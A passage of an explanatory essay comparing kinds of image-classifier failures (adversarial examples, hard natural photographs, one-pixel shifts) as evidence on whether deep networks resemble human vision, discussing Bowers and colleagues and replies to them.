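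Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a clearer division between ordinary and crafted errors on an artificial visual problem whose true class boundary they knew. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near that boundary, on pictures that were also harder for people, while crafted errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted the attacks to pictures the problem could produce, 90% of the crafted errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary ones. If the same is true of photographs, a typical natural error is more excusable than a crafted one, and so is weaker evidence that classifiers differ from people. Collections such as ImageNet-A avoid this problem partly because people picked the clearest photographs by hand.

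### Testing a hypothesis instead of collecting failures

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) disputes the common view that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. That view rests partly on how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict human errors. Bowers and colleagues want models to explain the results of experiments in which researchers change one variable to test a hypothesis.

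Mayo describes an experiment of this kind. People and networks learn to sort objects into categories determined by how the objects' parts are arranged. The researchers then rearrange the parts, so that what was above is now below. People usually put the rearranged object in a different category, while the network keeps it in the old one, apparently because it learned the parts but not the relation between them. This is better evidence for the claim about cues than a misclassified photograph, because nobody needs to search for the network's weak spot, people take the same test, and the researchers know what they changed.

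The published replies defend networks on different grounds. Schrimpf and others object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative model and avoid the public benchmarks that compare models with brains and behaviour. This objection matters when choosing a model to work with, but the best available model may still use the wrong cues. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks as a general framework that researchers can extend, and don't want individual psychological findings to obscure the larger picture.

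*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) also reports that networks often reach human accuracy using very different strategies from people, and that this problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. Jaini and colleagues, by contrast, found that CLIP and the very large ViT-22B made more human-like errors than ResNet-50. Both findings can be right, because a network's errors can become more human-like while its strategy becomes less so.

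In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers complains that reviewers and editors favour findings that networks resemble humans. He reports that conferences three times rejected his group's toolkit for running psychological experiments on networks. If he is right, the literature makes networks look more human-like than they are. But striking failures attract researchers too. Zhou and Firestone write of a "cottage industry" producing adversarial images, so selective publication may bias the literature in both directions.

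### Search, base rate, human control and cause

We can compare the kinds of failure by how hard someone had to search for them, how often they occur without a search, how well people do on the same test, and whether researchers know the cause.

| | One-pixel crop shifts | Filtered hard photographs | Small crafted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None | Through a large pool of pictures, using a model's errors | Through possible pixel changes, usually using a model's weights |
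| Base rate | About 5% of labels change for ResNet-50 | Unknown for ImageNet-A | No everyday rate, because an attacker has to make them |
| Human control | Only the researchers' own inspection for whole photographs | Two trained annotators, on a cropped version | Experiments with hundreds of people |
| Known cause | Largely aliasing | A mixture of framing, clutter and confusion about the object itself | Predictive features that people barely use, and blind spots of single models |

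Failures that nobody constructed are much better evidence about reliability, and one-pixel shifts are the best of these because we have a base rate for them. For the claim about cues, the ranking is nearly reversed. The cause of one-pixel-shift failures is the best known, but it has little to do with cues, and hardly anyone has tested people on these shifts. Crafted changes take the most searching to find, but they have been used in the largest human experiments, and Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures provide the most direct test of what a network has learned.
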